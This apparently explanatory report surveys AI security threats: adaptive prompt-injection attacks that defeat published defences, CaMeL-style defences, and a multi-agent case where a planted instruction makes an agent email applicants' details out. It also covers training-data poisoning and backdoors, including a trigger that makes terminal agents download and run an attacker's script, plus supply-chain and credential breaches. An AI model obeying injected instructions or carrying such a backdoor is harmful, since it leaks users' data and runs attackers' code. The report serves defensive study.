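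| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that marks untrusted text or repeats the user's task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| An optimised safety prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
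| A hidden test that the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Bypassed in every case; 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

RPO and Circuit Breakers protect mainly against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, while the other defences address prompt injection. The rates come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which defence is best. Comparing each defence with its original results is more informative. Fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, compared with 96% for adaptive ones. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together succeeded on every case. A low attack success rate on a fixed test is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker, which is a problem for any rule that relies on testing.

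Unusually, these attackers had plenty of computing power and could see how each attempt had scored. Someone who emails the retailer may never learn what the assistant did, but they can practise elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues never got feedback from the agents they targeted, yet Data Sentinel still missed about 92% of their emails.

Nasr and colleagues see some value in detectors because they are easy to install and they stop careless or opportunistic attacks. David C recommends measures that make prompt injection harder, but warns against products that claim to "stop" it.

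### Why small failure rates add up

Suppose a filter stops 99% of malicious emails, and each email has an independent 1% chance of getting through. The chance that the filter stops 1,000 in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so the attacker is about 99.996% likely to get at least one through. With only 69 emails, the attacker has about an even chance. Sending them costs almost nothing, and the attacker can spread them across many companies that use the same assistant.

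A miss rate of 1% is realistic. Anthropic tested its browser extension against an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work, and the attacks succeeded about 1% of the time. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that rate as still a meaningful risk.

Real attempts are not fully independent, however. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a single attack on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 99% by the 24th attempt. It reached only 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards, according to VentureBeat. Some attacks probably fail for the same reason every time. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so the agent's surroundings can matter as much as the model.

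Newer models are harder to fool. The system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on testing the model, gives an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The earlier Opus 4.8 scored 5.5%, and two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, scored 2.6% and 2.8%. The Decoder reports that none of the attacks worked in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic has released newer models since then.

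These are large improvements, but they do not make repeated attacks harmless. If each attempt had the same chance of success, a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts would rise to about 74% after 1,000. The Opus 4.6 results suggest that simple repetition would succeed less often than this, though an attacker who learns from each failure might do better. Even if the 129 scenarios are typical of real attacks, zero successes is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

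### Designing for a model that will sometimes be fooled

The repeated-attempts calculation shows how likely an attacker is to fool the model eventually, but not how much damage follows. A designer can accept that some injections will work and limit the damage they cause. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reviews a paper by 11 researchers who propose several ways to do this. Each makes an agent safer by deliberately preventing it from carrying out arbitrary tasks, which also makes it less flexible.

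CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is one of the best-known designs of this kind. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it separates planning from untrusted data. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program to do the job. Separate software runs the program and stores whatever the tools return, without showing it to the planning model. If a step requires reading an email or summarising a document, the program passes the text to a second model that has no tools. The software also tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block a tool call that would send private data to the wrong person.

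For the retailer, the program might open the latest email, look up the sender's record, have the second model draft a reply, and send it to the sender. An attacker can request fifty addresses in the malicious email, but the program has no step that fetches them, and the model reading the email cannot add one. The attacker might still influence the reply's wording.

This protection comes from the system's structure, so it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. However, the planning model has to set out the steps before the email is read. The plan can include alternatives, such as one branch for refunds and another for late deliveries, but the system can't easily handle a request that no branch covers.

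Estimates of how much this kind of defence reduces an agent's usefulness vary widely. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that use tools. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). The researchers' own system, SecureClaw, completed 59. The researchers had an interest in their system doing better, and they had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the test. The agent would probably have failed some of the tasks even without a defence.

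Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss by running the same models with and without CaMeL on 112 multi-step professional tasks. With CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models seem to write better plans, so the loss from this kind of safety measure may continue to shrink.

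The same researchers found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents work together. They set up a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. They had also planted an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent correctly treated the summary as untrusted, but then pasted it into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as instructions from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

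The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, resembles a parameterised query. One agent sends another a trusted instruction and supplies any untrusted values separately, so those values never reach the receiving agent's planning model. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The extra protection reduced task completion by another 3.2 percentage points on average. Multi-CaMeL's design is stronger evidence for it than these attack rates, because the tests used a fixed set of attacks and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL.

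Neither version prevents an attacker from steering an agent between branches already in its plan. This matters more as tasks become more open-ended. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design for agents that operate a whole computer and must plan for whatever might appear on the screen. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. A language model chose the path at about 24 of the 40 branches, and misleading text on the screen could influence its choice. The design therefore suits the retailer's repetitive correspondence better than a general assistant meant to do anything its user could do at a keyboard.

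## How can a model be compromised during development?

CaMeL protects an agent from hostile text in the emails and pages it reads, but it relies on a trustworthy planning model. If that model learned something harmful in training, it could write a harmful plan in response to an ordinary request from the retailer's own staff. An attacker can compromise a model during training through the text it learns from, the labels people attach to examples, or the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning. An attacker can also tamper with the finished models and software packages that developers download.

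### Poisoned training data

During pretraining, the first and longest round of training, a model learns from an attacker's text as it does from any other. If a few hundred documents contain the same odd phrase followed by the same kind of output, the model learns to link the two. Because the phrase appears almost nowhere else, the rest of the training data does little to weaken the link, and the phrase becomes the trigger for a backdoor.

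*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to compromise a model. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and a run of random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

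The experiments tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents across 72 models in all. Success was measured by the perplexity of the output, which is higher when the tokens are less predictable. An attack counted as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200.

The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, learned from about 260 billion tokens. The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, which is about 0.00016% of that data. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data. The attack still worked on the largest model, even though the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller.

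Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would mean 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 poisoned documents, and larger models would take more work to poison. A developer could then dilute the poison by collecting more clean text. If a fixed number of documents is enough, extra clean text doesn't help, and collecting it from more websites gives the attacker more places to plant poisoned documents. A developer could also meet a target of 99.9% clean data and still have a backdoored model. To prevent that, a filter has to catch nearly all of a few hundred documents among millions. If it catches nine in ten, the attacker can still get 250 through by writing 2,500.

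The percentage of training data that is poisoned still matters for cruder sabotage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much random corruption of the training data worsens a model's predictions on clean text. The damage followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a depend on the model and how long it trains. The experiments used larger poisoned shares than studies of backdoors do. Someone who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore has to supply much more text than someone who wants to plant a hidden trigger.

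The 250-document result has important limits. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety guardrails. The researchers didn't test models above 13 billion parameters or check whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main difficulty has always been getting a page into the training data, since anyone who could guarantee a place for one page could make it longer.

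### Getting poison into the data and making it do harm

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how hard it would be to get poisoned text into training data through public comment sections. The researchers examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then added poisoned comments to saved copies of pages with comments and ran the copies through a typical process for preparing training data. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for format, language and quality.

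Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. The researchers think automated commenting could do this. The true number of pages may be higher, because a page that displays comments won't necessarily accept one from a bot. But the filters alone offer little protection. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. The same researchers found that this removes the gibberish but leaves about two thirds of planted false claims.

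The same researchers also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on poisoned data that favoured one company over a rival, such as Airbus over Boeing. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning removes more of the bias from larger models.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with a much more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. The poisoned text taught the agents to respond to a trigger by downloading a script from the attacker's server and running it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, and so can use a single backdoor for many different attacks.

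The researchers pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then trained them on clean data to act as agents. In one version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which someone at that company might type in a routine request. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. The attack succeeded on 13.1% of requests with the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), 51.9% with the middle one and 92.7% with the largest (4 billion). CaMeL would not keep this trigger from the planning model, because the trigger comes from the user.

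The most effective documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note on a software change that mentioned the trigger and the command together. Sample conversations showing the agent misbehaving are easier for a filter to recognise, and they worked on only 3.2% of requests with the largest model.

A poisoning rate of 0.1%, however, meant about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500, a weaker trigger (a rare string of characters hidden in material the agent reads) worked on 1.4% of requests, compared with 20.0% at the full amount. That is a barely measurable effect from ten times as many documents as the gibberish attack needed, so the figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to every backdoor. The test with 2,500 documents was a single run and didn't use the more dangerous file-path trigger, so the number of documents that trigger needs is unknown.

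The two 2026 studies may have found different effects of model size because one planted a general bias towards a company and the other planted a backdoor. Clean fine-tuning data contains plenty of ordinary answers that could correct the bias, but it hardly ever contains the backdoor's trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain rare associations better. Neither study used a model above 4 billion parameters, so the question raised in 2025 about much larger models remains open.

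### Labels and fine-tuning data

Some models learn from examples that people have labelled. Suppose the retailer trains a model to spot fraudulent refund claims, using past claims that staff marked as genuine or fraudulent. An attacker who can edit those records could flip the labels. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, distinguishes label flipping that lowers overall performance from backdoors that preserve accuracy on clean inputs. The retailer could notice a general decline by testing the model on carefully checked claims. But it might miss an attack that flipped labels for only one unusual kind of fraud, because overall accuracy would barely change.

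Chat models also learn from human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and training rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. Researchers have planted backdoors by poisoning this preference data. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors, though researchers have studied this less than the poisoning of web pages.

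The same team also planted a backdoor during fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on harmful questions paired with refusals, and on harmful questions containing a trigger paired with full answers. The model then refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for people to check a good part of them, but an insider or a supplier can change them directly, without going through a web crawler.

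Safety training may not remove a backdoor that an attacker planted earlier in development. In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that the backdoors survived safety training, especially in larger models. They didn't test backdoors planted during pretraining, but Hu and colleagues have since shown that backdoors from poisoned web data can also persist through later training. Their file-path backdoor worked on 92.0% of requests after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last.

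### Looking for a backdoor in a downloaded model

A firm that builds on an open-weight model inherits any backdoor in it, and ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal one. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models in Hu and colleagues' study averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and never issued the malicious command on a standard set of terminal tasks. A tester would have to guess the trigger, which could be a word, a whole sentence, a writing style or a faint pattern in an image.

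More specialised methods look for traces of the backdoor itself. The survey groups them by when defenders use them, which also determines what access they need:

| Defence | What the defender needs | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove suspicious examples before training | The training data | The original developer |
| Limit the influence of suspicious examples during training | The data and control of the training run | The original developer |
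| Scan the finished model, or flag inputs that set off a backdoor | The weights and a small set of trusted examples | The original developer, or anyone with an open-weight model |
| Check an agent's actions before they run | Control of the agent's tools | The firm that builds or runs the agent |

Hu and colleagues add the defence in the last row and consider it the most practical. Whatever the trigger, an agent with their backdoor has to issue a command to do any harm, so surrounding software can block commands that aren't on an approved list, ask a person to confirm them or run them in an isolated environment. This is also the only defence in the table available to the retailer, which rents its model and can't inspect the weights. It works less well if the harmful output looks like normal work. For example, a backdoored coding agent might add a subtle flaw to each program it edits. Hu and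 colleagues consider this case particularly worrying but did not test it.

### Model files that run code

A downloaded model file can also run malicious code on the computer that opens it, before anyone gives the model any input. Weights are only numbers, but many Python programs save them with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and some of these instructions call a Python function by name. Normally the function rebuilds a table of weights, but an attacker can name one that runs a system command instead. The command runs while the file is loading, with the permissions of the person who opened it. The model may then work normally, giving the user no reason to suspect an attack.

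Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so loading a file doesn't call functions named in the file. This protects the computer, but the file can still contain a backdoored model, because backdoored weights are also just numbers. Some models also come with their own Python code, and a safe weights file is little help if the user agrees to run that code.

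### The LiteLLM compromises of 2026

Attackers can also run code on developers' machines by tampering with the software packages used to build AI systems. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Test versions of PyTorch, a popular library for building models, used a component with the same name, which normally came from PyTorch's own server. Python's installer downloaded the malicious package instead, and it collected files and login keys from the machines that ran it.

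LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to many companies' models, suffered two larger attacks in 2026. The firm that built the retailer's assistant might use LiteLLM without knowing, because other packages install it automatically.

The attack on LiteLLM began when a group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). LiteLLM's automated build system installed the compromised scanner, which exposed the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. On 24 March, the attackers used those credentials to upload two malicious versions. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they bypassed the project's usual release process and left its public source code untouched, so a customer who reviewed that code would not have detected the attack.

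The malicious versions searched for server login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. They encrypted what they found and sent it to an internet address that looked like LiteLLM's own. The second version also added a type of file that Python reads every time it starts, so the malware could run even in a program that never used LiteLLM.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more plausible because, by its count, LiteLLM normally gets roughly 1,700 installs a minute, which would produce only 68,000 in 40 minutes even if every one fetched the newest version. Over the longer period, 119,000 downloads would be about 46% of normal traffic, and the other installs presumably came from systems set to use an older version.

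Download counts are a poor measure of the number of victims, because automated systems may install the same package many times a day. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations, but cautioned that this figure was a reconstruction of how many were exposed and still needed independent verification.

One confirmed victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Nolan describes only theft, not changes to training data. But an intruder who can copy a supplier's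 data may also be able to change it, so a compromised package could lead to data poisoning.

LiteLLM then rebuilt its release system with isolated environments and stricter checks, but attackers got through again in October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the second attack to a file that the company had accidentally published in May, which contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company removed the file but didn't revoke the key. An attacker used the key to enter the tool and steal an access token for all of LiteLLM's code repositories.

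*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that the attacker eventually had three stolen tokens. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. LiteLLM's own release system published the packages on 21 October. They stayed on PyPI for about two hours and were downloaded about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use.

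The two attacks needed different defences. After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived publishing credentials with short-lived ones tied to an approved release process. This makes that attack harder to repeat, but it couldn't identify the October package as fake because that package came through the project's real release system.

PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that blocks any package published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have protected users from both attacks, because each ended sooner than that. But a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless users make an exception for them, and it works only if somebody else finds the malware during the wait.

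### Adversarial examples

Attackers can also exploit weaknesses that nobody planted. An image classifier learns boundaries between categories, and these often run very close to ordinary images. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to push it across a boundary.

*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam et al., 2026) examines an extreme case, in which changing a single pixel of an image changes the label a model gives it. A program can find such a change by trying many positions and colours, keeping those that most reduce the model's confidence in the correct label, and combining them into new attempts. The program needs only the model's outputs. The attack works best on low-resolution images, where each pixel carries more information.

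Researchers disagree about why models are so fragile. One explanation listed by Halder and colleagues is that models respond to small changes in a nearly linear way, so thousands of changes too small to see can add up to a large one. Another is that models learn patterns that do predict the right label but are easy to disturb. If that is correct, the weakness comes from the same learning that makes the model accurate, and removing poisoned data from the training set wouldn't fix it.

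### Which of these attacks have happened outside the laboratory?

Sceptics can fairly say that much of this research consists of demonstrations. Souly and colleagues say they did not show a complete poisoning attack, Graf and colleagues posted no real comments, and Hu and colleagues attacked models they had trained themselves. Morshed and colleagues, who found 32 studies of one-pixel attacks that met their standards, criticise the field for relying too much on simple test datasets.

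The objection fails for software packages. Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in seven months, and PyPI has also analysed an attack on ultralytics, a Python project for computer vision. These attacks put malicious code on real machines, and in the October case the attacker soon tried to use the stolen credentials. The evidence of harm from malicious model files is less clear. Security companies have found such files on public model-sharing sites, but that doesn't show the files harmed anyone, and some are researchers' tests.

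The lack of confirmed poisoning attacks is only weak evidence that there haven't been any. A backdoor does nothing visible until someone uses the trigger, which could be years after the attacker published the poisoned text. Credential-stealing malware is easier to notice because it has to send data out, and users reported the March packages to PyPI within 80 minutes.

Attackers also have good reasons to prefer packages. A cloud password stolen through a malicious package is useful the same day, while someone who poisons web pages has to wait for a new model without knowing whether the text got into its training data. Controlling packages and credentials is therefore more urgent for a firm like the one that built the retailer's assistant. Poisoning deserves more attention from the laboratories that train large models, because a backdoor in one model could spread to every product built on it.

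## What new openings does deployment create?

Selling one model to many operators creates many attack surfaces, because each operator connects it to different data, accounts and services. If a laboratory sells the same model to a furniture retailer and a hospital, an attacker who fools the retailer's assistant can reach customers' addresses, while the same trick at the hospital might reach medical records. These openings exist even if the training data was clean and nobody tampered with the software packages.

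Each AI tool a company connects to its systems adds access that someone has to track. Suppose the retailer adopts five tools: the email assistant, a website chatbot, a coding assistant, a meeting transcriber and a document summariser. If each connects to six internal systems, such as email, shared files and the customer database, the retailer has 30 access relationships to track. Many services also grant access separately for each user, so if 50 employees each connected every tool to every system, there would be 1,500 permissions. For each permission, somebody should know what the tool can read, what it can change and whether anyone still uses it. The retailer would have just as many permissions to track even if the models resisted every attack. The Oxford research centre GCSCC (2026) recommends that organisations assess such risks continuously and put safeguards around the whole system.

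### Servers that anyone can reach

A company that runs an open-weight model itself usually puts it on a server, which accepts requests from other programs at an address called an endpoint. Some of the software for this doesn't require a password by default because its makers expect developers to run it on their own machines. If someone runs it unchanged on a cloud server that accepts outside connections, strangers can use the model at the company's expense and may be able to read the company's data.

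*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a September 2026 scan by the company Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Scans like this send simple requests to large numbers of internet addresses and record the replies. Only 2% of the endpoints, or about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which makes a server refuse web requests that lack a valid password or key.

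A stranger could not necessarily have used the other 36,000. Some applications load a page for everyone and then ask for a password on it, which is a real check but not an HTTP gate. Others may have been empty test servers, or decoys like the ones VulnCheck runs. Mysterium VPN also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells a privacy service and regularly publishes research on exposed systems, such as *Millions of Publicly Exposed .env Files Put Internet Services at Risk* (Mažonaitė, 2026), a study of configuration files that often contain passwords. The scan is good evidence that operators often leave AI servers visible to outsiders, but weaker evidence of how many an outsider could break into.

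The security company Intruder found a similar problem by searching public records of the certificates that websites need for encrypted connections. It picked out names starting with "ai." or "llm.", along with names linked to popular AI software, and found just over 2 million hosts with about 1 million exposed services. Many of the hosts seemed to be fresh installations with no authentication. The method misses servers with less obvious names, so Intruder describes its sample as only a slice of what is exposed.

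A server can also require authentication but accept a publicly known key. LiteLLM, the library that attackers compromised twice in 2026, can run as a gateway that holds a company's keys for several model providers. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz found 3,074 of these gateways on the internet, and that 294 accepted the sample administrator key. Anyone who tried that key could get the provider keys, and in Wiz's tests it also provided a way into the permissions system of a cloud account. A scan that only checked whether a gateway required authentication would probably have counted these 294 as protected.

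Tool servers are riskier to expose than models because their tools can take actions. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* explains that outsiders can ask an exposed MCP server for a list of its tools and then call them directly, without having to trick a model through prompt injection. If the retailer left such a server open, a stranger could call the tool that looks up customers. Censys, which scans the internet for exposed systems, collected the names and descriptions of the tools on each server but never ran them, so it did not confirm that each tool would have worked. Many of these servers probably have other flaws too. Girnus and colleagues found that injection flaws account for more than 60% of the recorded vulnerabilities in MCP servers.

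### How access tokens turn one breach into hundreds

Even a well-protected company usually lets outside services into its systems. When a retailer's employee connects a chatbot to the customer database, the employee approves the connection, and the database then gives the chatbot's maker an access token, a long string of characters that software presents in place of a password. OAuth, the usual standard for this, keeps the employee's password from the chatbot's maker and allows the token to be limited to certain data or actions.

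But most of these tokens work for whoever holds them. The employee has already logged in and approved the connection, so the database accepts the token without a password or a code from a phone. Many services also issue a refresh token, which lets software obtain new access tokens for weeks or months without further approval from the employee. The chatbot's maker has to store tokens for all its customers, and a thief who finds them can enter every customer's systems.

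This happened to Salesloft, a US sales software company, in August 2025. Its product Drift is an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on companies' websites and records likely buyers in services such as Salesforce, a widely used customer database. According to Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The attacker later got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and stole the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.

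From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used these tokens to export large amounts of data from the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers, then searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and credentials for the data storage service Snowflake. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls the attacker UNC6395, said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. They included security companies such as Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. The attacker also read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August.

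These customers had authorised Drift, and Salesforce treated requests with Drift's tokens as coming from Drift, so the attack worked even if customers had made no mistake with their own passwords. Google found no vulnerability in Salesforce itself. Some of the damage also reached the customers' own customers. The records stolen from Cloudflare included the text of support requests, in which people sometimes paste keys and passwords. Cloudflare searched the text and found 104 of its own access tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

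The attacker didn't need to fool Drift's model, and the same theft could have happened through a calendar app with the same access. The breach is therefore strong evidence that delegated access is dangerous, but not about language models. It matters for AI because an assistant's usefulness depends largely on how much it can read and do, which gives operators a reason to approve broad permissions. A token that only let Drift add new sales contacts would have been far less useful to a thief than one that could export years of support requests.

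### Who else can read a prompt

Operators can usually find a list of the services they have authorised, but they have more difficulty finding out which companies handle a prompt after it leaves their systems. Many applications send prompts to an aggregator, a service that offers hundreds of models through a single connection. The aggregator forwards each prompt to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own or rented computers, and that provider may pass it to another provider.

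The industrial security company Dragos tested what happens to prompts along the way. Its researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026 (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). Each prompt contained a web address and login details that appeared nowhere else, including working Amazon cloud keys for empty accounts that recorded every attempt to use the keys. Any use of these addresses or login details means that someone has read the prompt containing them, and Dragos can trace that use to the exact model, route and privacy setting (KBY Technologies, *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*).

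The researchers found that attackers had been stealing data from three inference providers since mid-July or earlier. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, Dragos sent a couple of hundred keys to one provider during a few short periods in late October, each key in a single request. The attacker stole all of them, sometimes tested them within hours, and tried to use them to create new accounts and access AI models on Amazon's cloud. Dragos thinks real customers' prompts were almost certainly copied too, since the provider processed them alongside the planted ones.

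Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before they reached a model. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived, though this has not been confirmed as the cause. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were sent under Zero Data Retention, a popular privacy setting under which a provider promises not to keep prompts and replies after processing them. Copying on arrival would explain why the setting didn't help, since the intruder would have the prompts before the provider finished processing them.

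Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace, anyone could offer to run models, and some sellers listed the lowest prices, switched on logging and read the prompts they received. Someone on a home connection in France took credentials from two prompts and typed them into login screens by hand. One of those credentials had reached the marketplace through a separate routing service that forwarded some of its traffic there without telling customers. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it could not identify. Intermediaries may also change what a model is told, since one seller added around 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

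The researchers also found that an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory had opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of the requests marked as Zero Data Retention or no data collection. Some of the prompts had gone to American companies that resold the models. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, later said a similar problem occurred because its security monitoring had recorded web addresses from some requests and automatically opened some of them, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language account from the community site anoni.net. MiniMax said it had found no sign that prompts or replies had reached third parties in any other way.

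Dragos hasn't named its laboratory, so the two accounts may not concern the same company. Automatic security checks could explain many of the opened links, but they are a poor explanation for one incident. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt, someone posted the prompt's secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and people opened it on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had access to a stored copy.

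The aggregator OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had removed three providers (*Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers*, 2026). It also withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution, and said the findings did not show a breach of its own systems. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the removed providers are the three that Dragos found, so a customer who used one of them depends on a private notification to find out.

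The experiment is unusually convincing because the use of a planted secret is direct evidence that someone read the prompt. It probably undercounts leaks, since a thief who copied prompts without trying the keys or links would leave no trace. But the providers weren't a random sample, so the results can't show what share of the industry has been breached. The retailer could reduce its exposure by sending prompts directly to the company that runs the model and keeping passwords out of them.

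### How secure are AI suppliers?

Planting secrets in prompts takes months, so companies that want to compare thousands of suppliers usually scan them from the outside. Black Kite (2026), which sells security ratings, did this for its *AI Supply Chain Report*. *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Black Kite scanned 18,160 companies with AI at the core of their products and flagged at least one critical unpatched vulnerability at 34.2% of them, or about 6,200.

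The scan identifies which version of a program a company appears to run and checks that version against a list of known flaws. It doesn't test whether an attacker could use a listed flaw. The company may have repaired the program without changing its version number, or switched off the vulnerable feature. Black Kite's research chief, Ferhat Dikbiyik, calls each result "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole".

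Black Kite's closer check of one flaw gives some idea of how large the error could be. Rapid Reset lets an attacker knock a web service offline, but only if a particular feature is switched on. Version matching flagged the flaw at 2,902 companies. When Black Kite tested for the feature, it confirmed that 963 of them were exposed, found that 1,059 had switched the feature off everywhere it looked, and could not check the other 880. Between 33% and 64% of the flags were therefore correct. Dikbiyik considers Rapid Reset a stricter case than most, and nobody has published a similar test for the other flaws, so applying this range to the 34.2% would be a guess. That figure is still best read as an upper estimate of the share of suppliers that had a critical flaw the scan can detect.

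The same study found that 6.8% of companies had employee logins in data stolen by malware. The rate was 1.7% for companies with ten or fewer employees and 60.0% for those with more than 1,000. Larger companies have more computers to infect, and Black Kite did not calculate a rate per employee, so these rates don't show that small suppliers are more careful. But choosing a large, established supplier doesn't rule out stolen logins. Cloud solution providers had the highest rate of any supplier type, at 19.9%, compared with 4.1% for companies that develop models and platforms.

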